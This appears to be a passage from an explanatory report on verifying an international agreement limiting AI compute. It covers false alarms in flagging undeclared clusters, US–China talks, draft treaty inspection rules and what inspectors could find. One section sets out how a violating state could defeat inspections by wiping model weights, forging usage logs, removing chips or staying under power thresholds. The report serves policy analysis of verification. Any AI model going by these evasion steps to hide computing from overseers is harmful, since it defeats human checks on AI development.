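Most innocent owners could plausibly clear themselves quickly. A smelter can show its sales, and an innocent company can provide its building plans and chip purchases. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest sites to distinguish from AI clusters by air, but their owners can also clear themselves easily, because Baker and colleagues note that outsiders can check the results of mining almost with certainty. Military sites are the exception. A government may refuse to explain an innocent one, as Syria claimed to be doing,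 and such sites would make up a growing share of the unresolved cases.

The figure for real cases is less certain, because a violator knows that questions will come and has years to prepare an answer. If half of the violators explained away the suspicion, the share of real cases would drop to about 31 percent, and the whole procedure would catch only 45 percent of violations. The clarification step works best if the answer has to include something an outsider can check, such as a delivery record that should match the chipmaker's own.

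New, independent evidence would help more than another round of questions. To raise the probability of a violation from 45 to 90 percent, the evidence would have to be about eleven times as likely to appear at a violating site as at an innocent one. An unexplained delivery of AI chips might be that strong, but another satellite image of the same cooling towers would not be, because any mistake about the first image would also apply to the second.

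The invented rates also depend on the size at which analysts flag a site. Lowering that threshold catches more violations but also flags more smelters. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that science cannot settle where to set it. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents of an agreement presenting every undetectable case as proof that nobody can verify it.

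### How the signal differs from an explosion

A nuclear explosion produces a signal at a particular time and place, and the signal has few innocent explanations once fresh radioactive gases are detected. An AI cluster draws power all day for years, as do neighbouring sites, and nothing about that power use is specific to a violation.

Any nuclear explosion breaches the test-ban treaty, but having 100,000 chips is lawful everywhere today, and under most proposed agreements it would remain lawful for a state that declared them and followed the rules. Analysts would therefore look for sites that don't match the list of declared ones, which is closer to the IAEA's work than to test-ban monitoring. The quality of the declarations would matter at least as much as the quality of the satellites, because with a complete list analysts could cross off the known clusters and spend their time on the remaining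 sites.

The gases from a nuclear test soon decay, but a data centre stays where it is, so a government could spend weeks asking questions without losing the building as evidence. Once investigators had cleared a smelter, they would not need to check it again every year. The 42 alerts in the example would therefore mostly be a problem in the first round, and analysts could then concentrate on new sites and changes at old ones.

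The danger is what the cluster does before anyone acts. Daley calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" that can produce evidence before the model is finished. But he warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A run might take a few months. Construction gives more notice, since Horinger took 20 months to go from cleared land to its first working building, but for much of that time it would have looked like any other construction site.

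## Who could order an inspection of a suspected AI cluster and what it would find

No international agreement gives any government or organisation the right to inspect an AI cluster in another country. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither promise involves visits. Researchers have proposed several inspection systems, which differ most in who would decide when inspectors go in.

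### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments discussed AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The next round was scheduled for November, according to China's account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

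The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents with their own models. A channel for such warnings could help after an accident, but a government hiding a cluster would have no reason to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November round of talks took place.

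Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Chinese state media reported Xi's call to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the same day Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). He would probably count an international body with access to American data centres as globalist regulation.

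The United States and China both have some domestic checks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six American companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public. Those rules would seem not to cover a cluster that served only its owner or the army. Domestic checks could help a government answer questions from a foreign government, but they give the foreign government no access of its own.

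### A proposal drawn from 33 treaties

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, starts from the history of arms control. It grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The data cover 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of the mechanisms, and an international body provides the inspectors in 4.9 percent. In treaties with more members, an international body provides them in 47.4 percent. These percentages are consistent with a split of 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms, in which case 47.4 percent would be 18 of 38. The numbers are small and several mechanisms come from the same treaty, so they show only a tendency. A practical reason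 for it is that hundreds of states can't easily organise inspections of one another. International inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means come from bilateral treaties, and they conclude that such a clause would be novel in a multilateral AI treaty. This seems to be wrong, because the test-ban treaty, which 188 states have signed, contains one. The existing clause helps their proposal, since it means that many governments have already accepted the idea.

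The essay proposes a new organisation with a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any readings companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would routinely visit the largest facilities. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any state having to make an accusation. The essay does not specify how large an anomaly would have to be, and it lists calibrating the triggers among the work still to do.

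### A draft treaty with two vetoes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly fewer than some well-known models needed in 2025. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.

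For suspected sites, the draft allows challenge inspections on the following terms:

- Any member may request one on the basis of credible information, and the Executive Council can also propose one itself.
- The Council must approve it by consensus. At first the Council has two members, the United States and China.
- The inspected state must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Until then, officials from other members may watch the site and check people and vehicles that leave.
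- Both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors.
- No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets only a three-quarters majority stop an inspection. Under their draft, however, either the United States or China can stop one by withholding consent, even if the suspected site is its own. Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement is viable without both countries, and that both will have outsized influence anyway.

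A veto might not end the dispute, because the draft also permits "Protective Actions". A state with credible evidence of a serious violation may sabotage the site by computer or, as a last resort, attack it. The Council would review the action, but the state would not need its approval to begin. This threat would put heavy pressure on the suspected state to let inspectors in. It would also make an unresolved false alarm far more dangerous than under the test-ban treaty, where a failed vote leaves the accuser with a diplomatic grievance.

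### Designs that depend on the chips

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, focuses on what one state could prove to another. It rates rules about computations in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It finds that satellites and intelligence can show only the broad outline of another state's activities, such as its investment in power, so checking what the chips compute requires that state's cooperation. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a state could avoid the single large building that a power-based trigger depends on.

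Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes another design, in which an agency modelled on the IAEA would receive figures on computing use directly from the chips. This would work for owners who use registered chips. A state hiding a cluster would use chips that do not report, so the agency would still need another way to find them and a right to enter the building.

### Three decision rules for one building

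Suppose an agreement requires its members to declare every cluster of more than 10,000 AI chips. Grid data from one member show a new 150-megawatt load that runs day and night. Satellite images show a new windowless building with rows of cooling units next to the substation. The member has not declared the building. By Epoch AI's usual ratios, an AI cluster drawing that much power would hold about 60,000 to 96,000 chips. The government says the building is a cryptocurrency mine.

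If AI inspections used the test-ban treaty's voting rule, a government would have to accuse the suspected state and win 30 of 51 votes. If the accused state said the site was a cryptocurrency mine, reluctant members would have a respectable reason to abstain. They would also have less shared evidence than in a nuclear case, because the best satellite images would come from the accuser. The rule would be hard to abuse, since a company's foreign rival would need the support of 30 governments to get a look at its technology. These obstacles would stop most false alarms from leading to inspections, but they would also block many real cases.

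Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's red-light rule, the inspection would go ahead unless 31 of 41 council members voted within 12 hours to stop it, so the suspected state's friends could hardly ever block it. A government could use such requests to harass a competitor, and an AI cluster may contain models and methods that a rival would want to see. But the convention's members have been too cautious to use the rule, so a suspected building might go uninspected because no government requested an inspection. A false alarm would lead to a visit only if a government was willing to request one under its own name.

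An automatic trigger could require an inspection whenever an undeclared load of more than 100 megawatts lasts 30 days, unless the owner proves within ten more days that the power has another use. The owner of a real cryptocurrency mine could do that easily. Nobody could block an inspection once it was triggered, but the suspected state could avoid the trigger by keeping each building at 99 megawatts, falsifying the grid data, or generating its own power on site, although large generators show up in satellite images. A state that wanted to exhaust the inspectors could also build cheap mining halls and refuse to explain them.

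The table's last column uses the earlier invented example, in which a round of questions cut 42 alerts to fewer than four cases, of which 1.6 were real.

| Rule | Who starts it | Who can block it | Most likely abuse | Violations inspected, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban vote | An accusing state | 22 of 51 council members | Allies protect a violator by abstaining | 0.8, if each case has an even chance of passing |
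| Red-light rule | An accusing state | 31 of 41 council members | Repeated requests against a competitor | Up to 1.6, or none if no state asks |
| Automatic trigger | The monitoring data | Nobody, once the load qualifies | Decoys, or sites just below the limit | 1.6, if the load appears in the data |

An automatic trigger without the round of questions would send inspectors to all 42 sites. This would be less impractical than 42 test-ban inspections, since visiting one building doesn't require 150 tonnes of equipment or a search of 1,000 square kilometres. But 40 of the visits would find smelters, mines and ordinary data centres, and their owners would complain with good reason.

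### The case for a trigger without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not use challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. No state has used the challenge inspections allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which fits this argument, although fear of exposing intelligence sources or inviting a request in return could also explain it. An automatic trigger would avoid most of these problems, since no government would have to request the inspection or explain how it knew about the suspected violation.

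Using the same numerical threshold to trigger inspections in every country could also make an inspection less insulting. A visit would not mean that anyone had accused the government of lying, and the government could admit inspectors without seeming to give in. The nearest precedent, the IAEA's special inspection, also doesn't require a state to make an accusation, but it did not get inspectors into the North Korean sites.

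The test-ban treaty is a precedent against automatic triggers. Its negotiators could have tied inspections to the International Data Centre's screening scores, but they left the judgement to governments, even though scientists understood the signal well and the treaty bans the act outright. Governments would probably be even less willing to accept an automatic trigger for AI clusters, where the activity is legal and the signal is an electricity bill.

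### Objections to automatic inspections

The sovereignty objection is that a state would have to agree in advance to foreign inspections in cases nobody can foresee, and would lose its chance to persuade a council to vote against them. China would not accept even a simple majority vote for test-ban inspections. A possible answer is for the trigger only to oblige the state to explain the load, with a council voting on an inspection only if the explanation failed. This would be easier to sign, but 22 abstentions could again block an inspection.

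Automatic inspections would also fall mostly on the United States and China, because a country with hundreds of large electricity users would set off more alerts than one with five, even if both were honest. Those two countries also have the most to lose from spying. An inspector looking for undeclared chips would walk past the cooling design, the network layout and perhaps screens showing a model in training.

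Rivals would have to agree on a threshold for inspections, and the choice of unit would favour one side. At the efficiencies Epoch AI estimates for Horinger and Abilene, a threshold of 100 megawatts would cover a Chinese site with 48,000 H100 equivalents but miss an American one with 120,000. China would want a higher threshold for less efficient chips. A threshold based on computing capacity would require analysts to know which chips were in the building, which they can't see from outside.

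The rivals would have to renegotiate the limit each time it was lowered to account for better chips. To avoid this, the MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change some thresholds immediately when waiting would be dangerous. Each change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, so the United States or China could still reject it.

Publishing the threshold also lets violators know how large a cluster they can build. The organisation could keep the number secret or add random visits to smaller sites, but a secret number would undermine the argument that the same open rule applies to everyone.

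### What inspectors could establish inside

An inspection could quickly show whether the invented building was a cryptocurrency mine or an AI cluster. Mines that use this much power mostly run machines built for a single calculation, and an expert could tell them from AI servers by opening a few. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips can be recognised by features such as their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. If the agreement requires states to declare clusters, finding 60,000 undeclared AI chips is enough to prove a violation, whatever the chips were doing.

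Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same AI chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. If the rules include a duty to declare clusters, inspectors can instead check whether certain objects are in a certain building, which they are good at.

They could check several other things, with less certainty:

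- **Chip counts.** Inspectors can record serial numbers and compare them with the register and the manufacturer's delivery records. A chip that appears in the sales records of a company in a third country would show how the owner obtained it.
- **Networking.** Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, at least with the methods of 2025. Fast cabling between thousands of servers shows that the owner could train a large model there, but not that it did.
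- **Power records.** At 150 megawatts, the building would use about 108 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. The electricity company's meter shows when the load began and whether it ever stopped, and the owner of the cluster may not control those records.
- **Usage logs.** The software that assigns work to the chips records who used them and for how long. The owner can delete or forge these logs, but a log that shows idle chips would contradict a meter that shows full load.
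- **What the machines are running.** Inspectors would see only what the operators left running, and the operators could load a harmless program an hour before the visit.

For declared clusters, the MIRI draft proposes re-running the workloads an owner reports, to check the report. Inspectors could do the same at a suspected site if the owner supplied the code and data, but a violator would supply them only for innocent work. Interviews with engineers might be more useful, especially if inspectors could speak to them in private.

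A forbidden training run is even harder to catch because a large cluster could finish it in hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A cluster of 96,000 H100s, 6,000 times as many, would need about three hours if the chips worked together equally well. Even inspectors who arrived within a day would probably find the run finished. They could still stop the owner from using the cluster again, and the risk of discovery might deter others.

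### What a few days' notice could erase

Radioactive gas at a nuclear test site decays at a rate nobody can change, and the underground cavity remains. The evidence in a data centre does not disappear by itself, but the owner can deliberately remove the most important parts.

| Evidence | What the owner could do in six days | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy them and wipe the originals within hours | Possibly copies elsewhere |
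| Usage logs | Delete or rewrite them | Backups, and the memories of staff |
| Chips | Drive them away | Empty racks, delivery records, images of the trucks |
| Network cables | Remove them | Cable trays and ducts |
| Power history | Little, if the electricity company keeps it | The meter readings |
| Substation, cooling and building | Very little | Nearly everything |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. The chips are much harder to hide. The 96,000 chips would fill 12,000 eight-chip H100 servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms, for a total of 1,560 tonnes, or 78 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each. If two people needed an hour to remove and pack each server, the job would take 24,000 person-hours. About 330 people on 12-hour shifts could finish in six days, and finishing in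 one day would take 2,000 people.

The 24-hour limit in the MIRI draft is therefore much stricter than the test ban's six days, but the draft's clarification procedure weakens that limit. A state has five days to answer a question, so if the accuser asks first and then requests an inspection, the owner has at least six days' warning. Questions meant to rule out false alarms would therefore give a violator time to clear the building. Under the test-ban treaty, some xenon is lost during the same questioning, but the delay doesn't help a tester remove the cavity.

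Watching a suspected site's exits from the moment someone asks about it would be a partial remedy. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left. The MIRI draft allows checks on departing vehicles only after the Council has called for an inspection. Before then, satellites could photograph a convoy, but they might miss a few vans at night or under cloud.

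Inspectors who arrived too late could find a hall with 150 megawatts of power and cooling capacity, thousands of empty racks and an owner who said the equipment had never come. They would be in a position like the IAEA's in Syria after the demolition, with strong evidence that a facility had existed but weak evidence of its use. Electricity meter records could settle part of the dispute, since empty racks would not have used 150 megawatts.

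### Managed access for trade secrets and model weights

The test-ban rules on managed access would not work in a data centre without changes. A restricted-access site can cover four square kilometres, more than almost any data centre building, so a government could put the whole cluster inside one and keep inspectors out. An AI agreement would need to limit what inspectors may look at rather than the area they may enter.

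Inspectors could gather much of the necessary evidence without seeing anything secret. The owner could turn off screens, cover the network equipment of unrelated customers and have its own staff open the servers, while the inspectors chose which ones to open. If the owner had hidden 1,250 servers containing 10,000 AI chips among 12,000 machines, inspectors who had 28 machines opened at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the hidden servers. A sample would not give a full count, but the owner could fill that gap with delivery records that had the prices removed.

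Proving what a model does without revealing the model is much harder. The remedies Harack and colleagues propose include narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and a "mutually verified data center", whose equipment both sides have checked and trust. The inspected state could send sensitive information there, and computers would test it against the rules without showing it to the other side. The MIRI draft relies more on people and procedures. Inspectors approving medium-sized training runs see the data under supervision and may not take storage devices away.

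The draft also lets sensitive sites, such as military clusters, have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other states may consider this unfair. The arrangement would put the weakest checks on the places where a government would most naturally hide a forbidden project. Syria and North Korea both said their suspected sites were military.

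Inspectors could leak secrets. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also limits staff to seven years of service. An AI inspectorate would struggle to recruit experts, and inspectors who left might join competitors of the companies whose methods they had seen. Banning inspectors from taking such jobs would protect the secrets but make recruitment even harder.

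The main objection to the technical remedies is that nobody has shown they work against a hostile host. Harack and colleagues themselves rate rules on data centre computations as unverifiable today. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to report reliably on their own use would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. The CTBTO has rehearsed managed access against uncooperative hosts, but AI companies and governments do not seem to have held any comparable exercise, even for a task as simple as opening 28 servers in a working data centre over the owner's legal objections.
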